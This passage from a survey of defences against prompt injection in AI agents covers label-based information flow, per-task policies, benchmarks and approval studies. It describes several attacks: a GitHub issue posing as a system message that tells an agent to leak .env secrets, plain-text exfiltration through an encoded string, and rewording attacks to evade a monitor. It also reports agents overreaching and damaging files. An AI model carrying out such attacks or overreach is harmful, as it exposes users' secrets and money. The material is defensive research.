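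The rules reduced successful attacks on the ordinary agent from 152 to zero, and no attacks succeeded against the other agent when it used them. Hiding data recovered some of the lost utility everywhere except in travel, where the rules blocked little and GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. Using OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, raised FIDES's travel score to 68 percent.

The researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a company cannot know in advance which data attackers will use. The absence of successful attacks therefore shows that the rules work when the labels are right, but not that people will label their data correctly.

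FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, so an agent can't copy secret data to someone who isn't allowed to read it. It does not prevent implicit flows, such as a routine message that the agent sends only when a secret balance is above $10,000. Costa and colleagues considered noninterference too restrictive because it would essentially forbid any public action after the agent had read a secret.

### A malicious GitHub issue

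Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) applies FIDES to an agent that sorts GitHub issues, the bug reports that people submit to a software project. The agent can read issues, read and write the project's files, and post public comments. The example needs only two confidentiality labels, "public" and "private", which are simpler than lists of readers.

An attacker submits an issue about a failed build. The issue ends with a paragraph, made to look like a system message, that claims the user has authorised access to the project's secrets. It tells the agent to open `.env`, a file that often holds passwords and keys, and to post the contents as a reply. In this example, the developer has turned off the feature that hides untrusted data, so the model reads the whole issue, and the attack fools it.

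| Step | Label of the new data | Label of the conversation afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks the agent to sort the issue | trusted, public | trusted, public | allowed |
| The agent reads the issue | untrusted, public | untrusted, public | allowed |
| The agent opens `.env` | trusted, private | untrusted, private | allowed |
| The agent tries to post the contents | none | untrusted, private | blocked |

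The file is trusted, but reading it doesn't make the conversation trusted again. The comment tool accepts only public data, and the conversation contains private data, so the agent may not post to a public place. This is Bell and LaPadula's ban on writing down. The integrity label plays no part in blocking the post, but it would matter if the attacker had asked the agent to change a file, because the file-writing tool refuses any call from an untrusted conversation.

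In this walkthrough the comment tool has no integrity requirement, because an agent that could not comment after reading a stranger's issue would be of little use for sorting issues. An attacker could therefore still get the agent to post a misleading public comment, as long as the agent had read nothing private.

The block also depends on the label on `.env`. If the developer had forgotten to label the output of the file-reading tool, the framework would have treated the passwords as trusted and public, and allowed the post. The developer can also set the framework to ask a person about a blocked call, and that person could approve the leak.

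### Progent's rules for each task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) restricts an agent's tool calls without labelling data. A policy lists the calls that the current task needs, with conditions on their arguments, and Progent blocks all others. Writing such a policy by hand for every request would be impractical, so a language model writes it from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

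In their example, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The list asks for a summary of recent emails on the user's Slack account. The policy model proposes allowing the agent to read emails, look up the account and post a message. This expands the policy, so it needs approval.
3. The agent finds that the account is called "alice". The policy model proposes limiting messages to that account. This narrows the policy, so it takes effect at once.
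4. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If this fools the policy model, it proposes allowing the agent to send email. That is another expansion, so the approver can refuse it.

A solver, a program that answers logical questions exactly, decides whether a change is an expansion. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ takes effect without approval only if:

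A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Progent therefore guarantees that the set of allowed calls never grows without approval. But the requests in steps 2 and 4 both come from emails, and the approver has to distinguish the legitimate request from the attack because the solver cannot.

In the revised version of the paper, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on ASB, another prompt injection benchmark. Utility stayed close to that of an undefended agent on both. In these tests, Progent automatically approved every policy expansion to simulate a careless user. The guarantee had no effect under that setting, so the low attack rates show how well GPT-4o wrote policies. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Only 6 percent of policy updates were expansions.

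Progent does not track where arguments come from. Its final policy in the example lets the agent send any text to Alice's account, including text that an attacker wrote. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) lists two limitations of Progent, its focus on tool calls and the danger that malicious tool results will lead the update mechanism to relax the policy.

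*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also derives permissions from the user's request. These permissions can have a budget and an expiry date, and nothing the model writes can widen them. The paper proves its guarantees for a strict version of the system, but all its experiments use a looser version that can restore a call the strict one would have blocked. The low attack rates it reports therefore apply only to the looser version.

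### Agent programs that must pass a type check

Zhou and colleagues' system, ELBA, requires the model to write its actions as programs in Haskell, a language in which a program's type shows what effects it can have. A compiler checks each program before it runs. Suppose a developer wants an agent to add only genuine entries from DBLP, a database of computer science papers, to a bibliography. The developer gives those entries a type that only the DBLP download function can create, and the function that writes to the file accepts only entries of that type. If the model invents an entry, the program fails the check, and ELBA returns the error so the model can try again.

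For files, ELBA uses capabilities in the original sense. A program receives an unforgeable token for a directory and can narrow it to one file inside. The program cannot turn text such as "/etc/passwd" into a token, so it cannot request that file. Askarov had to convert the poker game to Jif by hand. With ELBA, the model writes the program and corrects its own type errors, but a person still has to design the types.

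ELBA can also enforce information-flow labels through LIO, an existing Haskell library. Zhou and colleagues use this to enforce a policy based on Biba's low-water mark. When a model reads untrusted data, its privileges drop to those of the data's source. Unlike Willison's quarantined model, this model can still use any tool those privileges allow.

A worst-case test of the policy replaced the instructions of any model that read an attack with the attacker's text. Each of the four models faced 735 attacks. Without the policy, the models each resisted 425 to 621 attacks and completed 494 to 558 of the users' tasks. With it, they resisted every attack but completed only 294 to 351 tasks.

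### A calculus with a noninterference proof

Garby and colleagues set out to prove noninterference for agents, which neither CaMeL nor FIDES offers for arbitrary generated programs. They designed a small programming language, LLMbda, that attaches labels to every value and to the conversation with the model. A program can copy a conversation, let the copy read untrusted text, and then discard the copy. Programmers can therefore separate privileged from quarantined work themselves, wherever they need to.

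LLMbda also closes the leak that Fenton's program demonstrated. If a branch that depends on a secret tries to add a message to a public conversation, LLMbda stops the program instead of raising the conversation's label.

The proof has to allow for the fact that a language model may answer the same question differently each time. It compares two runs that differ only in data that an observer may not see, and looks at the probability of each visible result. If both runs always finish, these probabilities must be identical. If some runs do not finish, the difference Δ between the two sets of probabilities has a limit:

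Δ ≤ (d₁ + d₂) / 2

Here d₁ and d₂ are the probabilities that the first and second run never finish. If they are 2 and 4 percent, the visible results can differ by at most 3 percentage points. The theorem covers every program in the language, including programs that a model writes while the agent is running. A computer has checked the proof. LLMbda allows endorsement, but a second theorem shows that endorsing data does not weaken the secrecy guarantee.

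On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in LLMbda completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks turned off. Attackers succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. These two successes are consistent with the theorem, which limits how labelled data can influence results but does not guarantee that every attack in a benchmark will fail.

### Memory that keeps its labels

Many agents store information from one request and use it in later ones. Girrens and Wang describe a user who asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice, and on Tuesday to pay it. If an attacker has changed the account number, a defence that does not keep its labels between requests will treat the number as the agent's own knowledge.

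Their system, SPA, stores the labels with the data. On Tuesday the planning model receives a description of the saved invoice but not its contents. The model writes a complete plan, and SPA checks how secret and untrusted data would move through the plan before running any of it. If the plan fails the check, SPA ends the request without giving the model the reason, so the model cannot keep adjusting the plan until it passes.

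With these checks on, no attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, and 0.2 percent succeeded on a version with several requests in a row. The share of tasks completed fell from 53.0 to 29.0 percent on AgentDojo and from 62.5 to 35.3 percent on the other version. This was mainly because many legitimate tasks use outside data in consequential actions, such as paying an invoice using the account number printed on it.

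*ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) applies Biba's low-water mark to an agent's memory. Web pages and tool results get the lowest integrity level, called Evidence, and a summary gets the lowest level among its sources. The model also counts as an Evidence-level source, because an attack may have influenced what it wrote, so its notes stay at that level until the owner approves them. While they are Evidence, the agent cannot take a payee's account number from them.

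ClawMMU also handles revocation, which was difficult in capability systems because copies of a capability could be anywhere. Each stored item has a counter, and anything derived from the item records the counter's value. If the owner reports an invoice as forged, its counter rises from 0 to 1. When the agent next tries to use a summary that recorded 0, ClawMMU detects that the summary is out of date. So far ClawMMU is only a design, with no measurements of how often it would interrupt users.

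*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) also starts from Biba's principle, but adds a way for untrusted information to become usable. An agent may pay into an account listed on a stranger's invoice if two independent trusted sources, such as a company registry and the bank, confirm the account number. Otherwise the user must approve that exact payment, including the amount. This resembles Clark and Wilson's separation of duties, with a second source in place of a second employee. It has the same weakness, because the system has to know that the two sources are independent.

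Louck tested attacks that disguise where information came from, for example by getting the agent to rewrite a web page as its own note. They succeeded up to 68 percent of the time against other kinds of defence and never against Louck's, across eight models. Louck designed both the defence and the benchmark. The exhaustive computer check behind the security theorem covers a small model with three stored items and at most two sessions. Part of the argument for larger systems was worked out by hand.

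### Wrong answers in plain text

A malicious email can tell the quarantined model to return an empty summary. FIDES will then send the empty summary to the user's manager without breaking a rule, because the user asked for a summary and the manager is allowed to read it. Costa and colleagues note that a stricter policy could require the text itself to be trusted, but then the agent could not send summaries of strangers' emails.

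The other defences have the same limit. Progent does not stop a seller from persuading an agent to prefer the seller's product among several valid choices. Louck's system can show where an answer came from but does not prevent it from being biased. Hu and colleagues do not guarantee that the model will decide correctly, or that a summary in its memory is correct. Irvine and Levin raised the same objection to running office software on secure kernels.

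An attack can also bypass the tool checks through plain text. In an example from Willison's 2023 proposal, the quarantined model's output includes private data encoded as a string of seemingly meaningless characters, with instructions for the user to paste it into a website to get a funny picture of a monkey. If the user does so, the attacker receives the data without the agent calling a tool to send it.

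## How much useful work agents lose under these rules

Most of the defences that stopped attacks on AgentDojo also lowered utility, the share of legitimate tasks that an agent completes. AgentDojo may understate this loss, because an agent can plan almost all of the benchmark's tasks before reading anything. For example, an agent asked to pay a bill stored in a named file can plan from the start to read the file and then send the money. Only 6 of the 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan.

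### Tasks that change as the agent reads

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contains 60 tasks that all require such changes, covering shopping, GitHub projects and daily life. They average about seven steps across three applications, at least twice as many of each as in AgentDojo. The agent also has to follow at least one helpful instruction that it finds in outside data. Suppose a user asks it to pay a $600 bill. The bank replies that payments above $500 need a one-time password, which it has just emailed. The agent has to open the inbox, find the password and enter it, although the user mentioned none of this.

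Li and colleagues combined the tasks with 28 attacks to make 560 test cases, and tried ten defences. One of them, DRIFT, drafts a plan from the user's request and has a language model judge departures from it. These are the percentages of tasks that agents completed when there was no attack:

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 52 | 60 |
| CaMeL | 0 | 0 | 0 |
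| Progent | 7 | 25 | 13 |
| DRIFT | 30 | 37 | 33 |

CaMeL writes its program before the agent has seen the bank's reply, so the program contains no step for the password. Every task in the benchmark includes a similar surprise, so CaMeL's design led it to score zero with all twelve models that Li and colleagues tried. That score does not measure how much work an average user would lose, which depends on how many of that user's tasks are open-ended.

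DRIFT also starts from a plan, but it can accept some new steps. Progent can change its rules as the agent learns more, so its problem was different. Agents in AgentDyn have about 33 tools, and Li and colleagues found that Progent had trouble identifying which ones a task needed. Its mistakes accumulated over long tasks until it was blocking almost every useful tool.

Agents could lose just as much useful work under defences with no formal model. ProtectAI's detector, which looks for injected instructions, could not tell helpful instructions from attacks, and agents using it completed at most 2 percent of tasks. The larger version of Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in data, completed 55 percent of tasks, but 9 percent of attacks succeeded against it.

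Li and colleagues used older models for their main results because the training data of newer ones probably included the standard attack. The attacks were also weak. Fewer than 1 percent of them succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 without any defence. The benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how much protection the defences add, but this does not affect the figures in the table, which come from runs without attacks.

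Agents often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, so Li and colleagues instructed all of them to finish without asking. This limits what those figures show, because a person's approval might have restored a tool that Progent had blocked, though it could not have added a missing step to CaMeL's program. Three of the researchers had also helped build DRIFT, which kept the most utility of the defences in the table.

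### Do newer models lose less?

On AgentDyn, the gap in task completion between agents with and without a defence was mostly wider for better models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 72 percent of the tasks with no defence, 17 percent under Progent and 28 percent under DRIFT. GPT-5.1 completed 62 percent with no defence, 15 percent under Progent and 2 percent under DRIFT.

A separate team obtained similar results in November 2026. In *Evolution Under Fire*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the benchmark with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a more recent open-weight model. The model completed 41 of the 60 tasks with no defence, 4 under Progent and none under CaMeL or DRIFT. The Progent figure is lower than it should be because the team ran Progent without its policy updates.

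Wang and colleagues tested a competing defence, in which another AI model repeatedly rewrites the software around the agent and keeps versions that stay useful. The best version completed 39 tasks, losing almost no utility, and let through 5 of 560 attacks. However, nobody has proved what it will block.

Zhou and colleagues tested CaMeL with even stronger models (Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, GPT 5.4 and Sonnet 5). It completed 13 to 17 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks with policy checks off, but only 4 to 6 with them on. The models could evidently write CaMeL's programs well enough, so most of the loss came from the policies. Even a more capable model cannot complete a task if the policy forbids a required step.

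Command-line agents also lost useful work. *INFUSE* (2026) reports that Progent reduced the share of tasks completed by 64 to 75 percent on three of the four models tested for utility. A check modelled on CaMeL caused a smaller drop, but neither defence measurably reduced successful attacks. Both were adapted for the command line, so the results may not hold for the original systems.

### A simulation of label creep

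AgentDyn mainly tests what happens when a defence fixes the plan or the permissions too early. Label creep can block work even when the plan is right, and it gets worse when several agents share a job and pass information to one another. Gregory, Domico and colleagues simulated this in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), using more than 9,000 abstract tasks and no language model. Each task was a random set of 4 to 20 tool calls, some of which needed the results of others.

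Some calls in the simulation bring in sensitive data. An agent that receives such data becomes sensitive and stays that way, because the simulation allows no declassification. For a task τ and a network of agents G, the utility loss is:

L(τ, G) = number of high-sensitivity tool calls / total number of tool calls

A call counts as high-sensitivity if it brings in sensitive data or if the agent making it is already sensitive. To separate the effect of the network from the effect of the task, Gregory and colleagues compare each network with G_min, which directly links only those agents that must exchange results:

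excess loss = L(τ, G) − L(τ, G_min)

Suppose four agents handle payroll, budgets, the calendar and staff events. They make five calls, in the order shown. In one arrangement they contact each other directly, and in the other every message passes through a coordinator.

| Call | Direct links | Through a coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Payroll agent reads salaries | high | high |
| 2. Budget agent adds them up | high | high |
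| 3. Calendar agent looks up a public holiday | low | low |
| 4. Events agent drafts a notice about the holiday | low | high |
| 5. Events agent posts the notice | low | high |
| Utility loss | 2/5 = 40% | 4/5 = 80% |

The coordinator is labeled sensitive when it passes the salaries to the budget agent. It then passes that label to the events agent along with the holiday date, so a rule against posting sensitive data would block a harmless notice. The excess loss is 80 − 40 = 40 percentage points. If the agents had handled the holiday first, the loss would have been 40 percent in both arrangements.

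The full simulation gave smaller differences on average. With five working agents and four sensitive calls out of 20, a central coordinator added about 5 percentage points of loss, a hierarchy of managers about 4 and a ring about 3. A network with a direct link between every pair of agents added none. Networks with a larger share of the possible links tended strongly to have lower loss (a rank correlation of −0.96).

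Someone has to monitor each direct link between agents, and linking every pair takes 10 links for five agents and 190 for twenty. Using more agents reduced the loss of useful work because each agent held less information. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents, such as a banking agent that handles all financial data, also reduced the loss.

None of these arrangements removed the loss. In the example, the first two calls remain sensitive however the agents are connected. Gregory and colleagues conclude that design alone cannot prevent the loss and that systems will also need declassification. This conclusion follows partly from their assumption that labels can only become more restrictive. The formula also counts every sensitive call as lost work, although a sensible policy would let the budget agent add up salaries. The simulation is therefore better evidence for comparing arrangements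 than for estimating how many real tasks would fail.

### Counting approvals as well as failures

An agent can continue a task after a blocked action if a person approves the action. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, by researchers at Microsoft and two universities, argues that most comparisons are unfair to the defences because they ignore this. They score a defended agent only on what it finishes alone, but treat an undefended agent as if it could safely act without supervision. In practice, assistants such as GitHub Copilot ask the user before many consequential actions.

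The paper proposes two measures. Let v be the number of tool calls in a task that the policy does not allow, each of which needs a person's approval. Then:

human intervention load = sum of v over all completed tasks

TCR@k = completed tasks with v ≤ k / all tasks

TCR stands for task completion rate, and TCR@k is the percentage of attempted tasks that an agent completes with at most k approvals each. An agent might attempt ten tasks and complete eight, of which five need no approval, two need one each and one needs four. Its load is then 2 + 4 = 6 approvals. Its TCR@0 is 50 percent, its TCR@1 is 70 percent and its TCR@4 is 80 percent.

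The researchers then built PRUDENTIA, a version of FIDES whose planner has access to the policy, including the labels on its data and the rules for each tool. The planner must explain why it needs a hidden value before reading it. It can also prompt the user to endorse the data instead of approving each action. If a trusted colleague emails a list of ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once rather than approve all ten jobs separately.

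With GPT-5, the averages over five runs of AgentDojo were:

| Agent | Completed with no approvals (%) | Completed with unlimited approvals (%) | Total approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action | 35.1 | 72.3 | 52.0 |
| Ordinary agent that asks only when labels require it | 43.4 | 72.3 | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1 | 78.9 | 41.3 |
| PRUDENTIA | 72.7 | 80.0 | 7.3 |

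FIDES completes 57.1 percent of tasks, 15 percentage points below the ordinary agent's 72.3 percent. But the ordinary agent needs 52 approvals to reach that score and completes only 35.1 percent without them. Labels therefore increase the amount of work an agent can do alone at a company that already requires approval, but reduce it at a company that lets its agents act freely.

PRUDENTIA needs a capable model. With GPT-4o, it completed fewer tasks without approval than FIDES did (42.5 against 50.3 percent) and needed three times as many approvals. It also cost about two to two and a half times as much to run. The number of approvals leaves out failed tasks, so a low number can be misleading. FIDES needed only 7.8 approvals with GPT-4o, but it completed 56 percent of tasks, compared with 72 percent for the ordinary agent.

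No people took part in these tests. The researchers counted the calls that would have needed approval and assumed that someone would have approved them correctly. A real user tired of such requests might approve an attack. Endorsing an entire email is even riskier, because any instruction hidden in it becomes trusted too.

The gains also come from a benchmark that suits planning in advance. On WASP, a set of simulated web tasks such as upvoting a post, PRUDENTIA needed no approvals because it never had to read the post to decide what to do. AgentDyn's tasks do not suit planning in advance, and neither Li and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested FIDES or PRUDENTIA on them.

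### Ways to recover the lost work

Siddiqui and colleagues propose giving an agent's output only the labels of the inputs that influenced it, instead of joining the labels of everything the agent has read. In the coordinator example, the holiday notice would then stay public because the salaries had no effect on it.

The difficulty is deciding what influenced a language model. In *ROPE*, Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) object that when a system relies on a model's judgement to permit more flows, attackers can try to influence that judgement too. Neither AgentDyn nor its November rerun tested influence-based labels, so their results don't show how much useful work the method would preserve.

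Hiding untrusted data behind variables accounts for much of the gap in the GPT-5 results above, where FIDES completed 14 percentage points more tasks without approval than the ordinary agent with labels. But hiding data can also cause mistakes. Ma and colleagues describe a task in which the user asks an agent to send some access keys to Alice Miller, whose address is in the inbox. A defence called PFI hid the address from the planner, which invented one, alice.miller@example.com, and sent the keys there.

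Replanning lets the agent add steps after it has read something. Girrens and Wang rule it out, because each new plan would give an attacker's text another chance to affect what the agent does. DRIFT allows it under a model's supervision, and attackers can exploit that. When Ma and colleagues repeatedly reworded attacks to get past DRIFT, the attacks' success rate on one model rose from 7.1 to 28.5 percent.

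Ma and colleagues' own defence, ROPE, lets the agent choose its steps as it works but restricts where sensitive values, such as the recipient of a payment, can come from. Before the agent reads any outside data, a language model uses the user's request to set a rule for each of these values. The rule might require the value to come from the request itself, from a sender the user named, or from the user's own protected records. Ordinary code then checks each action against the rules. If the user asks the agent to follow the instructions in John's email about a software project, the agent can carry out steps that nobody predicted, if their sensitive values pass the check.

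With GPT-4o-mini, ROPE completed 37 percent of AgentDyn's tasks, compared with 47 percent for an undefended agent and 18 percent for DRIFT. Attacks against ROPE succeeded 0.3 percent of the time. ROPE chooses its rules separately for each task. When Ma and colleagues instead required every sensitive value to come from the user's request, the agent's completion rate fell to 18 percent.

Three people worked on both ROPE and AgentDyn, so the rerun by Wang and colleagues is a useful check. They used a different model to set the rules. With ROPE, the agent completed 30 percent of the tasks, and 4 percent of attacks succeeded. Those results are worse than Ma and colleagues reported, but far better than Wang's team found for CaMeL, Progent and DRIFT.

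Subagents can also recover some work if they keep some of their tools after reading untrusted data, as they do in Zhou and colleagues' ELBA. With policies on, ELBA completed 8 to 10 of the 21 Slack tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL. With so few tasks, the difference could be due to chance for some of the models. The difference was clearer when Zhou and colleagues repeated the tasks with attacks in the data. Under the most direct attack, ELBA completed 43 to 52 of 105 runs, and CaMeL completed 23 to 30. ELBA took about three times as long as CaMeL because its agents make additional calls to the model as they learn more.

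### When only untrusted data has the answer

Some losses remain even when the agent can replan and the labels are precise. In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, a user asks the agent to download an electricity bill and pay it, following the instructions in the bill. The account number appears only in the bill. When the agent tries to send the money, ROPE blocks the payment. An attacker could have changed the number in the bill, and checking where the number came from would not reveal the change.

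ROPE most often blocked legitimate work when the value an agent needed came only from a source that an attacker could write to. Across both benchmarks and all the models, 215 of 411 runs without an attack failed. ROPE had refused an action in 96 of the failed runs, and in 83 of those the needed value came only from such a source. Most of the other failures were not due to ROPE, since the agents also failed those tasks when undefended. Girrens and Wang's SPA also lost utility mainly because agents needed values that were available only from sources an attacker could write to.

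Biba's strict policy would block the same payment, and Clark and Wilson's rules would allow it only if a certified program could verify the account number. The agent needs evidence that the number is correct, which better planning does not provide. The user could include the number in the request, the electricity company could sign its bills, or the bank could keep a protected list of approved payees.

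## Who writes the labels and policies for an agent

Someone has to write that list of approved payees and decide which tools may change it. Most defences for agents depend on decisions like these. In the benchmarks, researchers who knew the tasks usually made them. A company that installs an agent has to make these decisions itself, unless it can leave them to the tools' makers, individual staff or a language model.

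### Three pieces of work for each tool

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a gateway that adds labels to existing tools. It sits between an agent and the tools that the agent reaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data sources. Whoever connects new tools has to supply three things for each one:

- a structured output format, which names the parts of a result so that each part can have its own label
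- a Python function that works out the labels of the result from the labels of the inputs
- a policy, in a language called Rego, that allows a call, blocks it or refers it to a person.

Microsoft's sample policy is for a tool that posts messages to a Teams channel:

1. If the agent has read nothing untrusted, the message goes out.
2. Otherwise, the gateway fetches the list of channel members. If all of them may read the text, the message goes out.
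3. If some of them may not, the gateway asks the user and lists those people.

The policy is short, but its author has to know Rego, understand labels and find out how Teams reports a channel's members. In step 1, the author also judges that a user's own request is reason enough to release any text. Jif programmers had to make the same kind of judgement at each declassification point.

Agents in AgentDyn had 33 tools on average, and Li and colleagues gave them between 27 and 39 depending on the type of task. Microsoft offers two shortcuts, built-in policies and labels inferred from hints that a tool's maker supplies:

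| Method | What someone supplies for each tool | Total for 33 tools |
|---|---|---|
| Everything by hand | output format, function, policy | 99 pieces |
| Built-in policies | output format, function, choice of policy | 66 pieces and 33 choices |
| Labels inferred from hints | three yes-or-no hints in place of the function and policy | 99 yes-or-no answers |

Inferred labels save the most work but are crude. They mark everything from a tool that requires a login as private, and they let a tool that searches the outside world receive only public data. After reading a public bug report through a GitHub login, an agent could not search the web for the report's error message.

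Even researchers avoid writing policies by hand. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates attacks, includes AgentDyn's tasks but doesn't test CaMeL on them, because CaMeL would need extensive policies for each set of tasks. The omission mattered little because CaMeL had already scored zero on AgentDyn.

The total work of labeling falls if a tool's maker does it once for everybody. GitHub, for example, labels the data its MCP server returns as public and untrusted if it comes from a public repository, and as private and trusted if it comes from a private one. Trusting data from private repositories assumes that nobody has copied a stranger's text into them.

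### Tools that nobody has labelled

Developers will forget to label some tools, so the default label matters. As in the GitHub example, Microsoft's version of FIDES treats whatever an unlabelled tool returns as trusted and public. Microsoft has asked developers whether the default should be untrusted. That would stop an unlabelled web page from triggering a payment, but passwords from an unlabelled tool would still count as public, so the agent could post them.

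The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has the opposite default. A tool's maker can describe it with four hints: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with the outside world. If the maker leaves them out, the agent's software should assume the worst on all four, according to the MCP blog. Microsoft suggests that destructive tools may always need a person's review. Under that rule, every call to a tool without hints would interrupt the user.

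A forgotten label can therefore cause a silent leak under FIDES's default and repeated confirmation prompts under MCP's. Many tool makers omit the hints, and some agent software does not strictly follow the cautious defaults.

### Hints from the tool's own maker

The maker of a tool may be the attacker. A malicious maker could label a file-deleting tool as read-only and cut off from the outside world, and Microsoft's shortcut would then allow every call. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review how software could use a hint it could not trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that software should ignore all hints from untrusted servers.

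The standard kept the hints but requires agent software to distrust them unless they come from a trusted server. In practice, most of that software trusts a tool once the user has installed it. Jif similarly trusted the labels on Java's libraries.

Even accurate hints are limited because each one describes a single tool. A tool that searches email is fairly safe alone but dangerous if the agent also has a tool that can send the results to a stranger.

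A company can rely less on tool developers if it keeps the labels at its own gateway. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, a master's thesis (Ntousakis 2026), describes such a gateway, Brown University's SAMOS. Each tool has one label for how confidential its sources are and another for how confidential the places it writes to are, so an agent with 33 tools needs 66 labels. Each label is either high or low. The tool's developer normally supplies the labels, and the company's administrator can add or change them.

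Labelling whole tools takes less work than labelling data, but a single label does not suit every tool. GitHub's tool for reading files works on both public and private repositories, so neither label is right for it. Ntousakis suggests changing the tool to report which kind of repository it has read, or splitting it in two.

In the thesis's one test case, an agent reads a public GitHub issue that contains an attack, and SAMOS then blocks it from opening a private repository. FIDES would let the agent read the repository but block the later public comment. SAMOS stops the attack sooner, but the same rule would stop an agent that needed private code to answer a public question. Ntousakis did not measure how often that would happen. He names manual labelling as the main limitation. SAMOS also relies on the tools behaving correctly, so it does not protect against a dishonest tool maker.

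### Users who set their own rules

Users know what they want an agent to do, so perhaps they should write its policy. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in August 2026 with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, including email, an airport trip and some shopping. The user's tasks required 11 of the actions. The other seven were overreach that no attacker had prompted, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass.

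One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model let eight actions through and referred the other ten, including all the overreach, to the participant. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| Result | Approved each action | AI model filtered | Set own rules |
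|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when the participant was asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Seconds spent on rules and decisions | 142 | 120 | 129 |

People who set their own rules blocked the least overreach. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and they usually said yes when asked. Participants approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never" for private information. That rule would not have interfered with any task, since none required private information, but participants could not have known this when they set it.

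The difference from the first group is statistically reliable, but the difference from the second is not after Yan corrects for multiple comparisons. Yan also added people to the third group after random assignment ended, though the result was similar without them.

Some of these approvals were reasonable. All 31 people who were asked let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight. But 15 of 31 also let it announce publicly that they were travelling. The categories were also broad. An "allow" for spending covered both the taxi the user had requested and the lounge pass. Narrower rules might work better, but users would have to write more of them.

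### Approvals without attention

When a policy asks a person to decide, the protection depends on that person reading the request. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its programming agent approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most prompts are probably for safe commands, so this figure alone does not show that users are careless.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what the testers understood to be a coding study, and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check using an AI classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

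Anthropic was arguing for that automatic check, which is part of its product. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. That could explain why so few refused the command, but it does not easily explain why refusals became rarer as sessions went on.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that gaps in user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported cases of agents damaging files. In 80 cases, the user had let actions run without prompts. In 31, the prompt did not show what the action would do. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers and found that 61 percent of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close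 review. Developers who had heard of security incidents involving agents were no more careful.

Users also write rules just to stop the prompts. By June 2026, about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any Python program, which Anthropic considers practically the same as allowing everything. SELinux administrators could make the same mistake with audit2allow.

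A better prompt might reduce the damage. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts. The paper's system, ConLeash, limits each such permission to, for example, one folder or one company's email addresses. Participants granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often with ConLeash as with ordinary prompts. The study was small, but the approach still gives some protection when the user clicks without thinking.

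### Policies written by language models

If people write few policies and approve too much, language models could write the policies instead. Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues (2026), in *Rising From the Ashes*, suggest that agents could watch how programs behave and write SELinux or AppArmor rules for each system. This would address the main reason so few outsiders wrote SELinux policies, but they report no measurements.

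*AgentSpec* (2025) tested safety rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote for three kinds of agent. The model received a description of each agent, its tools and a few sample rules. Its rules caught 87 percent of risky cases for an agent that runs code, 96 percent for a household robot and five of eight for a self-driving car.

The paper also reports a recall of 71 percent for the robot. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, infer from this that generated rules miss nearly 30 percent of the necessary constraints. That inference is doubtful because the figure covers only the robot, and because recall normally means the share of risky cases caught, which the original paper reports as 96 percent.

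The mistakes are more informative than the disputed number. When the examples named certain sensitive files, the rules protected those files but not similar ones. A rule meant to prevent harmful pouring banned all pouring, so the robot could not water a plant.

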